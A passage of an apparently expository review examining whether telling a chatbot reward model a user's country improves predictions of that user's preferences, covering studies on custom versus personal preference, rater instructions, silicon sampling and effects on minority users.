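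Showing that every country benefits is much harder than showing an average gain. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, calculate how many people each group needs before any test could reliably distinguish a gain for all groups from no gain for at least one. For accuracy, the minimum is

m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²),

where d is the number of equally large groups, ε is the smallest gain worth having and v is the acceptable probability of error. If v is 25%, the minimum group sizes are:

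| Number of countries | To detect a gain of 10 percentage points | To detect a gain of 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 people per country | about 11,000 |
| 64 | 420 people per country | about 42,000 |

These numbers are for the least favourable data, so some tests may need fewer people. But a dozen people per country is realistically too few to show that country conditioning benefits users in every country.

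Personalising a model can improve its average accuracy but make its predictions worse for some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) added age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea. The overall error rate on the training data fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. They propose that every group should do at least as well with its own personalised predictions as with a generic model or with another group's predictions. If a group does worse, the developer can go back to the generic model for that group. Likewise, if conditioning on country improved predictions for users in Brazil but worsened them for users in Chile, a developer could use it for Brazil and a pooled model for Chile.

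The developer also needs to recognise in advance which prompts country helps with. If the developer picks topics with large gains after looking at the test results, some of those gains may be due to chance. Even if country made no difference to any of 50 topics, testing each at the 5% significance level would still show a difference on two or three of them. A developer could use surveys to choose topics such as religion and sexuality, then check them on new data. The system would also have to identify those topics from the user's prompt alone, since it does not know how people in each country would react to the answers.

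Finally, country improves a prediction only if it adds to the information the developer already has. Jiao and colleagues show that the relevant quantity under log-loss is conditional mutual information, which is how much country reduces uncertainty about the preference once the other information is known. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends usable information to account for what is already known, so a developer can measure how much usable information country adds by comparing two models that differ only in whether they receive it.

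In the example where 40% of people in R and 80% in S prefer A, suppose that 90% of users in each country write in their national language and 10% write in English. If the choice of language is unrelated to preference within each country, knowing the language alone raises accuracy from 60% to 69% and reduces log-loss by 0.112 bits. Adding country raises accuracy only to 70% and reduces log-loss by another 0.012 bits. If R and S shared a national language, knowing the language would not improve the prediction, and the entire gain would come from knowing the country.

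The standard for including information should be higher when it is sensitive or users have to supply it. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend not asking for such information unless it demonstrably improves predictions. A chatbot provider can often infer a user's country of residence from the internet connection, so including it takes little effort, but the provider would usually have to ask for citizenship. Asking users how direct or detailed an answer should be takes no more effort than asking for their citizenship, and their replies would probably better predict which answer they prefer.

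## What is customary in a country and what a person there prefers

Suppose a user in Singapore asks a chatbot whether to move an ageing father into a nursing home. Knowing the country helps the chatbot work out which subsidies exist, whether the law obliges children to support their parents, and which languages nursing home staff are likely to speak. The country is also good evidence of local custom, meaning what most people there consider proper, which may be for adult children to look after their parents themselves. But it is weak evidence of what this user wants, which might be to keep the father at home or to be reassured that a nursing home is a reasonable choice.

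Everyone in Singapore lives under the same law, so knowing the country is enough to answer most legal questions. But people can know a custom, and have relatives who expect them to follow it, without agreeing with it. Two sisters with the same relatives may still want different advice. A reward model has to predict such preferences, while theories that treat culture as a property of groups are mostly about custom.

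### Own choices and local custom

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people what they would do when a personal preference conflicts with local custom. They started from NormAd, a collection of etiquette stories from 75 countries, and had the language model GPT-4o write a plausible reason for breaking each custom. For example, guests at a dinner in India are expected to wait for the host, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot.

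The researchers recruited 200 participants from five countries through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each participant read seven of 63 stories, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. For each story, they chose between the custom and the preference in answer to two questions: what they would personally do in that position, and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table gives the percentage of answers that went against the custom.

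| Participants' country | Own choice | What most people would consider appropriate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% | +12.1 points |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% | +5.3 points |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% | +2.1 points |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% | −3.9 points |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% | −7.2 points |

Brazilians departed from custom more often than they thought most people would approve of, while Americans and South Africans did so less often, perhaps because they would be polite even where they didn't think it was required. National individualism scores did not predict this pattern. The United States scores far higher than Brazil, yet Brazilians were the most willing to depart from custom.

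The five gaps average less than two points, but people whose answers differ in opposite directions cancel each other out. In Brazil, the two percentages imply that between 12% and 72% of the paired answers differed.

Some stories produced a much larger gap. In one, a Brazilian host offers coffee and the guest wants to avoid caffeine late in the day. Among Brazilian respondents, 80% said most people would consider it appropriate to accept, but only 20% would accept themselves. In another, a friend waves the person ahead in a queue. Most Brazilian respondents thought it appropriate to put the friendship first, but at most 20% would do so. Borah and colleagues chose these stories as illustrations, and the percentages suggest that only about five people answered each version.

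What people would do also differs from what they want. A guest who would rather decline the coffee might drink it to please the host, so the gap between custom and preference could be larger than the table suggests. But GPT-4o invented the preferences, and some participants may have followed the custom because late coffee doesn't bother them.

### Disagreement about one's own country

Participants agreed least about stories set in their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of people who chose the more common of the two options.

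| Setting of the story | Would follow the custom themselves | Said most people would consider the custom appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People probably know more exceptions to the customs they grew up with. Outsiders could also agree easily because the instructions explained that one option followed the local expectation, so someone who knew nothing about meals in Nepal could choose that option. The mix of stories also differed between the settings, so the own-country stories may have been more debatable.

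In such small groups, 80% agreement is also weaker than it sounds. If a researcher asks five people from an evenly divided population, the more common answer will get 69% on average.

In about 31% of answers to stories set in their own country, people disagreed that most others there would consider the listed custom appropriate. A developer who relied on a list of national customs would therefore sometimes be wrong about the customs. Gerhart had expected people to agree more when describing their country than when reporting their own values, but agreement was nearly the same for both, which gives that idea little support. Country may be much better evidence of custom than of preference when the custom is a well-known obligation, such as caring for parents, but only slightly better when it is a minor point of etiquette.

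Borah and colleagues asked six language models the same two questions. The models went against custom in 33% of their "personal" choices and 15% of their judgements about what is appropriate, so they separated custom from choice far more sharply than people did. They also overestimated how strongly some customs influence people's choices. In the queue story, 83–100% of participants would have kept to the order, compared with an average of 0–20% for the models.

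### Two answers from each participant

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re³Culture, a dataset that records both kinds of answer at greater length from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants picked questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and likely to divide cultures. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer, first as they thought their community would see it and then for themselves.

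One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. Answering for the community, they ranked modesty first and wrote that people should not stay in the background but should be humble about their successes. Answering personally, they left out modesty, ranked rewarding competence first, and wrote that nobody should ever have to stay in the background.

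Yao and colleagues report that participants' personal and community answers were similar but not the same. They chart the gap without stating its size, and any figure would be hard to interpret because of their quality rules. Reviewers sent work back for revision if more than 80% of a participant's paired answers were highly similar, so someone who sincerely agreed with local custom would have had to find differences. Reviewers also rejected community answers that they considered clearly inaccurate, stereotypical or typical of only a very small minority, which probably made people seem to agree more about custom than they do.

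In personal answers to a standard values questionnaire, groups defined by age, gender, region or ethnicity in the same country differed by an average of 0.306 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.354 points between countries. Some of these groups were small, so part of the 0.306-point difference may be due to chance.

Yao and colleagues also used the dataset to predict, from each person's questionnaire, which of two values that person would rank higher when answering a concrete question. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If people's own survey answers are such weak predictors of how they weigh values in a given case, the average of their compatriots' answers is unlikely to be much better. However, a language model translated the values people chose into the questionnaire's categories, and its errors would have lowered the accuracy.

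When Yao and colleagues asked language models to play members of a culture, the models' answers to the questionnaire were usually closer to the community answers than to the personal ones. A chatbot that receives only a user's country may therefore base its responses on what it has learned about local custom.

### What raters were asked

Asking raters "Which answer is better for people in your country?" provides evidence about custom, while asking "Which do you prefer?" provides evidence about each rater's own preference. Both kinds of rating enter a reward model's training data as a choice of A over B, so they can't be distinguished there unless the developer records which question was asked.

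Existing datasets use both approaches. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries which of four responses to everyday prompts they preferred. Many of the responses deliberately reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle between these values, but a substantial number leaned clearly towards each side. These results show more directly than a values survey which chatbot answers people prefer, because people were choosing between such answers.

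*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture in which raters ranked answers from most to least "culturally appropriate". But the raters' written instructions were to rank answers in order of "your preference to its quality", rely on a reference answer, and mark down factual errors. The ratings therefore combine custom, preference and accuracy. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters did most of the rating, and additional raters largely agreed with them. A few knowledgeable people may be enough to describe a custom, but they cannot show how divided a country's preferences are.

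The Brazilian coffee story shows what could happen if we confuse what is customary in a country with what a person there prefers. Suppose raters compare a chatbot answer that advises accepting the coffee with one that suggests a polite way to decline, and their choices match the percentages in the story.

| Ratings that answer the question about custom | Choices favouring "accept" | Lead of "accept" in the reward model |
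|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −1.39 points |
| A quarter | 35% | −0.62 points |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| Three quarters | 65% | +0.62 points |
| All | 80% | +1.39 points |

If the mixture is even, the reward model learns that the two answers are equally good, although one is clearly better for each question. Otherwise, which answer the model scores higher depends on how the developer collected the data.

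Mixing the two questions can also make country look like a more useful input than it is. If two countries had identical customs and preferences, but raters in one answered the question about custom and raters in the other answered the question about preference, a country-conditioned model would learn a difference of 2.8 points between them. It would also predict new ratings better than a pooled model, as long as the developer didn't change which question each country's raters answered.

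Developers can avoid this by asking all raters the same question, or by recording which question each rater was asked and giving it to the reward model as another input. The model could then learn what is customary from one set of ratings without treating it as what everyone prefers. This works only if raters answer the question they are asked, which is doubtful when the instructions are as mixed as those in CARE.

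Even when people are asked clearly what they prefer, their ratings reflect more than their values. Yao and colleagues examined the explanations that PRISM participants gave for their ratings in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. This is mostly an advantage for a reward model, which should learn what people like for any reason. But it suggests that national differences in values affect only some choices, even on the topics where they should matter most.

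### When users want the customary answer

People often want to follow custom even if they disagree with it. A guest who thinks wedding gifts are wasteful may still want to know what to bring, and may be annoyed by a chatbot that recommends bringing nothing. If most users are like this, a reward model that favours customary answers could serve them well.

Some evidence supports this. In stories set in their own country, participants chose the custom for themselves 66% of the time, despite a stated reason not to. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of chatbots that remember users' preferences, also treats custom as a limit on preference. Its annotators decided that a chatbot should ignore a stored preference that would conflict with communication norms or set an inappropriate tone. The test includes only cases on which all three annotators agreed, so it leaves out the debatable ones.

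Yao and colleagues also report that more than 80% of their respondents considered it at least "somewhat necessary" to align language models with their culture. The other options were "very necessary", "highly necessary" and "not necessary at all", so this figure includes people with only a mild interest. The question also didn't cover what a chatbot should do when a user's preferences conflict with their culture.

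The wish to follow custom is itself a preference, and people in the same country differ in how strongly they hold it. A third of the choices in own-country stories went against the custom. How much a person wants to follow custom probably also depends on the request. Someone writing to a future mother-in-law has more reason to care about custom than someone asking how to spend an evening alone.

A chatbot can also explain a custom without assuming that the user agrees with it. For example, it could say that a Brazilian host will probably expect a guest to accept coffee, then suggest a friendly way to decline. Users might prefer that answer to one that only recommends accepting, whether or not they want to follow the custom. If the request doesn't make the user's wishes clear, the chatbot can ask about them.

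The relevant customs may not be those of the user's own country. In the analysis by Borah and colleagues, the country where a story took place explained more of people's choices than the country those people came from. This may be partly because each setting had only a few stories, so the measured effect of a setting includes whatever was distinctive about its stories. Still, a British user who asks how to behave at a dinner in Nepal needs to know Nepalese customs, and a reward model that received only the user's country would apply British ones.

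## Tests of country information in language models and reward models

To measure how much country information helps a reward model, a developer could train the model with and without it, then compare how well the two versions predict the choices of new raters. Oh and colleagues did the first half of this experiment. Most other tests are of language models, and many check whether a model reproduces national averages rather than whether it predicts one person's preferences.

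### Reward models trained on one country's ratings

Oh and colleagues made seven national versions of an existing reward model from the OpenAssistant project, each trained further on PRISM ratings from one country. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the answer that new raters from the same country preferred.

| Raters' country | Starting model | Fine-tuned on the country's ratings | Best variant |
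|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% | 67.8% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

The best variant drops comparisons that the starting model already predicts confidently, on the assumption that they reflect tastes people share everywhere. It also gives a comparison less weight the more strongly the starting model disagrees with the rater. At the basic setting, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 instead of 1 if the starting model scores the rejected answer one point higher than the preferred one, and 0.14 if the gap is two points. Training mainly on the disagreements at full weight lowered average accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing. A model trained almost only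 on its own mistakes tends to reverse its scores everywhere, including where they were right.

Oh and colleagues report no control model fine-tuned on other countries' ratings, or on ratings from all seven countries together. The gain may therefore come from the type of data rather than from country. PRISM has its own mix of prompts, chatbots and rating scales, and a model could learn these from raters in any country. If, for example, the same number of ratings from other countries had raised average accuracy to 61.5%, country would account for only 0.6 of the 3.5 percentage points gained by plain fine-tuning.

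They compared their selected ratings, which reached 63.7%, with a random selection of the same size, which reached 60.3%. But both selections came from the same country, so the comparison tests the method of selection and doesn't answer the question about country.

One of their examples suggests that some of the gain has little to do with nationality. A Canadian asked whether it was too late in life to start learning Japanese. One answer was encouraging, while the other began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were asking the question. The starting model scored the second answer more than six points higher. The Canadian preferred the encouraging one, as people almost anywhere probably would. Fine-tuning on that rating corrects the mistake without using any information about nationality.

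Results for a stronger starting model, Tülu 3, also suggest that the OpenAssistant model's gain came mostly from the type of data. Fine-tuning Tülu 3 on each country's ratings raised its average accuracy only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Accuracy rose for New Zealand, Mexico and Canada, fell for South Africa, Australia and Israel, and stayed the same for Chile. Before this fine-tuning, Tülu 3 was slightly more accurate than the nationally fine-tuned versions of the OpenAssistant model. If national preferences had produced most of the OpenAssistant model's gain, Tülu 3 should have gained more from them too. However, Oh and colleagues suggest that a larger model may overfit small sets of ratings, which could have hidden a real benefit.

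The results for single countries are also imprecise. South Africa's percentages are consistent with a test of 281 comparisons, so its drop from 64.1% to 61.8% is about six comparisons. Mexico's gain of nine points is about 11 comparisons out of 122. Oh and colleagues' error margins cover only the differences between repeated training runs, and would be wider if they also covered the choice of raters in the test. The best variant's 63.4% is probably slightly too high, because its settings are the ones that did best when the researchers tried a range of values on the test comparisons.

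Another limitation is that all the conversations were in English. This could make country look less useful than it is, because Chileans or Mexicans who take surveys in English may have more in common with Canadians than their compatriots do.

Oh and colleagues also had the reward models score each possible answer to survey questions, and compared the scores with the percentage of people in the country who chose that answer. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the average for four countries rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. Chile, Mexico and Canada each gained about nine points, while Australia fell slightly. The researchers ran this test only for countries where their method had done best on PRISM. This test also lacks a needed control, because they did not check whether the Chilean model matched Chile better than the Mexican or Canadian model did.

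Researchers could instead calculate what share of the variation in the ratings themselves is between countries. This works best if many people in each country rate the same answers. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between Chilean and Canadian ratings may partly reflect what each group asked about. The survey of 15,000 people behind the Community Alignment dataset is better suited to this because it offered people prepared responses. It found substantial disagreement within every country.

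### Models trained on one country's survey answers

Agarwal and colleagues asked people to judge the effect of national training data. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the survey-based comparisons for one country, then showed evaluators in that country its answers next to another model's. The other model was the original Llama for some evaluators and a version trained on Community Alignment ratings for the rest. Each of the 176 evaluators judged ten pairs of answers.

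| Evaluators' country | Chose the survey-trained model over the original | Chose it over the model trained on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| India | 72% | 62% |
| Brazil | 58% | 52% |
| Japan | 71% | not tested |

Neither of the results for Brazil is clearly different from chance.

The evaluators chose the response "more typical of values commonly held in" their country, so these percentages do not show which answers people prefer. Agarwal and colleagues used this wording because they could not recruit representative groups, and a young man can judge what is typical of Japan without being representative of its population.

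Agarwal and colleagues also selected the 36 dilemmas, out of 900, on which automated scores for the two models differed most. This makes differences in values easier to see, so evaluators would probably find the models harder to tell apart on ordinary prompts.

Those automated scores come from comparing the model's answers with GLOBE, the survey of middle managers, which rates each country on nine cultural dimensions. A second language model rated each answer on the same dimensions, and the researchers measured how far the average ratings were from the country's GLOBE scores. Training on a country's survey answers reduced this gap by 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India. Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which could be due to chance. Even adding the country's nine GLOBE scores to the prompt did not reliably help, so a model may have accurate information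 about a country and still make little use of it.

For India, Agarwal and colleagues included a partial control by generating training data in the same way from fictional personas instead of survey respondents. This reduced the error by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same amount of survey-based data, so roughly two fifths of the improvement didn't require survey answers. The rest may come from Indian values or from using real survey answers of any nationality. Separating these explanations would require Indian evaluators to compare a model trained on Indian respondents with one trained on, say, Brazilian respondents. The five national models were also much more alike than the countries they represent, which suggests that much of what they learned was the same.

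Training on Community Alignment ratings brought the model somewhat closer to India's GLOBE scores but not to Brazil's. Brazilian ratings could still contain national preferences, because GLOBE relies on managers' descriptions of their societies, and what Brazilians want from a chatbot could differ from those descriptions.

### National averages

A language model may contain some information about national values without extra training. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this with the European Social Survey (ESS) and silicon sampling, a method in which a language model answers a survey as if it were a particular respondent. Wang described 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries to the model, one at a time, and collected its answers to 42 questions.

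For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers in each country and calculated the correlation between these 30 averages and the real ones. The table gives the median correlation across the questions for the model Qwen 2.5 7B, then for two predictions that use no language model.

| Information used | Median correlation with national averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
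| The same, plus the country's name | 0.52 |
| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 characteristics, including country | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, no language model | 0.55 |
| Region and national income per person, no language model | 0.62 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the country's name. Adding other details about the respondents did not consistently help, and adding income and education made the match slightly worse.

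The neighbouring-countries baseline predicts a country's average from the real survey averages of other countries in its region. It ranked countries about as well as the model did when given only the country's name. The gap between them was 0.03, which is smaller than the typical difference between two identical runs of the model. But the baseline was much better at predicting the averages themselves, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model with full profiles. The baseline did better on 41 of the 42 questions. The model's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, and when it was given only the country's name, its national averages were about a fifth as spread out as the real ones. A developer who wants national averages would do better to take them from a survey, or to estimate them from similar countries if the survey left one out.

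#### Naming the wrong country

Details in a profile other than the country's name can hint at where someone lives. A classifier identified the right country from those details alone 29% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. To check whether the name itself mattered, Wang replaced the country's name in every profile with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged.

On questions where higher numbers meant more of the quality in question, the median correlation between the model's answers and the respondents' real country was 0.56 when the model was given the correct country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model did not ignore the name, since a wrong one gave a lower correlation than none. But Wang found that with a wrong name, the answers correlated only about 0.01 more with the named country's averages than with the real country's, so they did not clearly move to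 the named country. The model seems to combine the name with other clues about where the person lives.

#### Answers in reverse order

On 11 of the 42 questions, the model with full profiles put countries in roughly the reverse of their real order. The strongest reversal, with a correlation of −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, a higher number means less agreement, as on a scale from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). The prompts gave only the numbers, so the model probably treated 5 as strong agreement.

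When Wang labelled the ends of the scale with words, the country's name improved the ranking on eight of the ten reversed questions in that test and on all the questions that weren't reversed. A developer who tested only the unlabelled scales might have concluded that the model had European attitudes to homosexuality backwards, when the problem was the answer format.

#### Larger models

Wang tested only two models, which are small by current standards (seven and eight billion parameters). Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked each model 101 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) for 13 combinations of country and language, and mentioned the country in three ways. They told the model that the user was from the country, asked it to answer as if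 it were from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

They then measured the distance between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers in the country, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even the best answer, yes, is 0.4 away. When the question was in English and the prompt mentioned no country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer the answers came when the prompt mentioned a country.

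| Model | User is from the country | Answer as someone from there | Predict someone from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

All the models except Claude did best when asked for a prediction. Asking for one reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about 20%, compared with 2% when the prompt only gave the user's country. That prompt asked for the model's own view, which might reasonably be the same for every user, so its small effect doesn't show that the models have little information about national values. A reward model with a country input has to predict how a person would judge an answer, so the prediction results are probably more relevant.

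Even then, country information helped much more with some questions than with others. GPT-5.4's predictions came 0.187 closer on questions about religion and science. This gain came mainly from the religion questions, on which the surveys also find large national differences. Its predictions improved only slightly for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, perhaps because the answers it gave without being told a country were already closer to what people there say.

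Trust in institutions was among the best-predicted topics in Wang's European data, with correlations near 0.80 for the police and parliament, but among the worst-predicted for Wedgwood and colleagues. GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that people in China report and predicted far too much trust in India. In Europe, trust is higher where governments work well by most outside measures, so a model can predict it from general knowledge, but this pattern may not hold elsewhere. A developer who tested a country input only in Europe could therefore overestimate how well it works in other regions.

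### Individuals within a country

Wang also checked whether the simulated answers matched those of the specific people described in the profiles. Within each country, the median correlation between respondents' real and simulated answers was at most 0.028 in any version of the main experiment, or less than 0.1% of the variance. An ordinary statistical model with five demographic characteristics reached 0.210, or about 4% of the variance, so the profiles contained information that the language models did not use. When Wang ran the same profiles twice, about 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random.

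Labelling the ends of the scales also helped here, raising the median correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions tested. The answer format therefore caused some of the failure to match individuals, but most of that failure remained.

The country's name could not have improved these correlations directly, because everyone in a country has the same one. It can still help to predict individuals when a developer has users in many countries. Suppose a model's national averages have a correlation of r with the real ones. Real answers also vary around each national average, and the model's averages contain no information about that part. So across all countries together,

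correlation with individual answers = r × √share,

where the share is the between-country share of the variance. With r = 0.52 and a share of 10%, the correlation is 0.16. If values are normally distributed, guesses about which side of the world median a person is on would then be right about 55% of the time. That compares with the earlier figure of 60% for a developer who knows the true national averages. The 55% also assumes that the developer corrects the model's habit of giving answers that are too high.

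A test on national averages does not necessarily show in which countries the model best predicts individual answers. For Switzerland, the model's averages across the 42 questions had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, but the average correlation for individuals was 0.014. For Israel, the correlation was lower for the national averages, at 0.75, but higher for individuals, at 0.077.

### How closely people's answers match a model's

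The strongest evidence that country matters for individuals comes from Wightman and colleagues. They put ESS questions about values and opinions to ten commercial language models and gave each survey respondent a match score with each model. For one question, the score is

1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's) / (number of possible answers).

They averaged this over the questions that every model answered. A person's overall score is close to 1 if they gave nearly the same answers as the model.

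Wightman and colleagues then tried to predict the scores of people they had held out of the analysis. Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation, depending on the language model, and 15% to 22% for most of the ten models. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation, religion and age, together explained no more than country did. Country and these characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so each added information the other lacked.

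Differences in those characteristics also accounted for little of the variation between countries. Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09, or about one point per question on a scale from 0 to 10. No single social characteristic produced a gap that large. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of education, income and so on, the spread of the national averages shrank by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model.

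These results favour using a user's country over a long list of demographic details, and country is far easier to obtain. But the results concern match scores, which measure how close a person's answer is to the model's, not which answers the person prefers. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 both score 0.73, although they disagree with each other more than either disagrees with the model. A developer who knows that Swedes tend to have high scores still cannot tell which of two answers about immigration a particular Swede would prefer.

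The result also depends on the language model. For the same respondents and answers, country explained 7.3% of the variation in how closely their answers matched Mistral Large's and 27.8% in how closely they matched Claude Opus 4.6's. Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, so its match scores partly measure how extreme a person's answers are.

Averaging over many questions also makes country look more informative than it is for a single choice. In the earlier example, country's share rose from 10% for one question to 27% for an average of ten, and it would be 31% for an average of 40.

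#### The 21 basic-value questions

When Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions on Schwartz's basic values, the results differed between language models. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium 3.5, country explained much less of the variation than before, and its importance relative to the social characteristics fell. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country remained much more informative than those characteristics.

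The wider set includes questions about the European Union, climate change and the rights of same-sex couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the answers may mostly reflect a country's politics and media. The basic-value questions leave most of that out. They ask respondents how much a described person is like them, which may encourage them to compare themselves with their compatriots.

Averaging fewer questions would also reduce how much country explains, but it should do the same for the social characteristics, so it does not account for the change in their relative importance.

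The better set of questions depends on what a chatbot's users ask. If they ask about adoption law or immigration, the wider set is probably closer to what they disagree about. Basic values may be more relevant to a request to make a cover letter more modest, though no survey question resembles that request very closely.

### What people say they want from AI

Surveys that ask about AI directly avoid having to infer what people want from chatbot answers from their general values. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked to describe how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by kindness and support at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

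People often disagreed about the same feature. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what the AI will say, 65% supported them and 23% opposed them. Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted answers that rely on experts, while others wanted unpopular views that experts might reject.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then looked for differences between groups, using cultural regions instead of countries. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people in the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for an AI that adapts to the user. Men were 12.5 points less likely than others to ask for kindness and support.

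A gap of 13 points sounds large, but it explains little about who asked for truthfulness. If a group makes up a fraction w of the sample and differs from everyone else by d, and a fraction p of all participants make the request, the group accounts for

w(1 − w)d² / (p(1 − p))

of the variance. This is largest when the group is half the sample. With d = 0.13 and p = 0.49, it cannot exceed 2%, however many Latin Americans took part. The same formula gives about 2% for the difference between men and others in requests for kindness. These are approximate because the gaps are adjusted ones.

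The regional differences are also tentative. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale searched many characteristics for patterns without predicting any in advance, so some of the patterns may be due to chance. But two people who classified the same answers agreed only moderately, and classification errors tend to hide real differences. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

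People's choices may also differ from their stated preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations for factual errors and found two in which the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Reward models learn from such choices, so even a perfect record of what each country's users say they want would not fully predict their ratings.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed larger national samples in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, with 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. They asked how far people supported adjusting AI systems' output for four purposes: accuracy, safety, reducing bias, and showing society as it ought to be. Americans supported all four more than Germans did, but people in both countries supported accuracy and safety most. Germans were especially cautious about the other two. Support also varied with people's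 experience with AI and their views on free speech, which explained more of the differences among Germans than among Americans.

If those attitudes carry over to ratings, a reward model would favour an accurate answer over an inaccurate one in both countries. Country would be more useful for choosing between an answer that describes society as it is and one that presents an ideal, because Germans and Americans differ more on that.

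## What happens to minority users inside a country

A country input can make a reward model more accurate for a country as a whole but less accurate for some of its people. Minority users, meaning those whose preferences differ from those of most people in their country, are most at risk.

Some minority users belong to an ethnic or religious minority, or live in a region with its own traditions. Others are migrants. A provider that infers the country from an internet connection treats someone who moved from Nigeria to Japan last month like someone who has always lived in Japan. A model with a single country input also ignores one of a dual national's two countries. Users can also be in the minority only in their preferences. A Brazilian who shares the majority's religion and ethnicity may want blunt answers where most Brazilians want gentle ones, and no census category would reveal this.

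Who counts as a minority user also depends on the question. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and so gets a model that is unsuitable in all three respects. If 60% of people hold the majority preference on each of these, and the three preferences are independent, 78% of people are in the minority at least once but only 6% are in the minority all three times. Almost everyone is in the minority on some questions, so the more serious worry is about people who are in the minority repeatedly.

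### A country with one minority group

In an imaginary country, 80% of people belong to a majority group in which 75% prefer answer A to answer B. The other 20% belong to a minority group in which only 30% prefer A, so 66% of the whole country prefers A. Most raters elsewhere prefer B, so a pooled model picks B, while a model conditioned on country picks A. The table shows how often each model picks the answer a person prefers.

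| | Pooled model picks B | Country-conditioned model picks A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 25% | 75% | +50 points |
| Minority group | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| Whole country | 34% | 66% | +32 points |

The national change is the average of the two groups' changes, weighted by size: 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 40 = 32. A developer who measured only the national average would see a large improvement and miss the minority's loss.

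However, group membership only partly predicts who loses. The 34% of people who prefer B include 20% of the population from the majority group and 14% from the minority group, so about three in five of the people who lose belong to the majority group. The 30% of the minority group who prefer A are better off.

#### When the minority gains

The result reverses if 60% of the minority group prefer A, rather than 30%. The minority is still less keen on A than the majority, but conditioning on country now raises the model's accuracy for the minority from 40% to 60%, because both groups differ from the rest of the world in the same direction.

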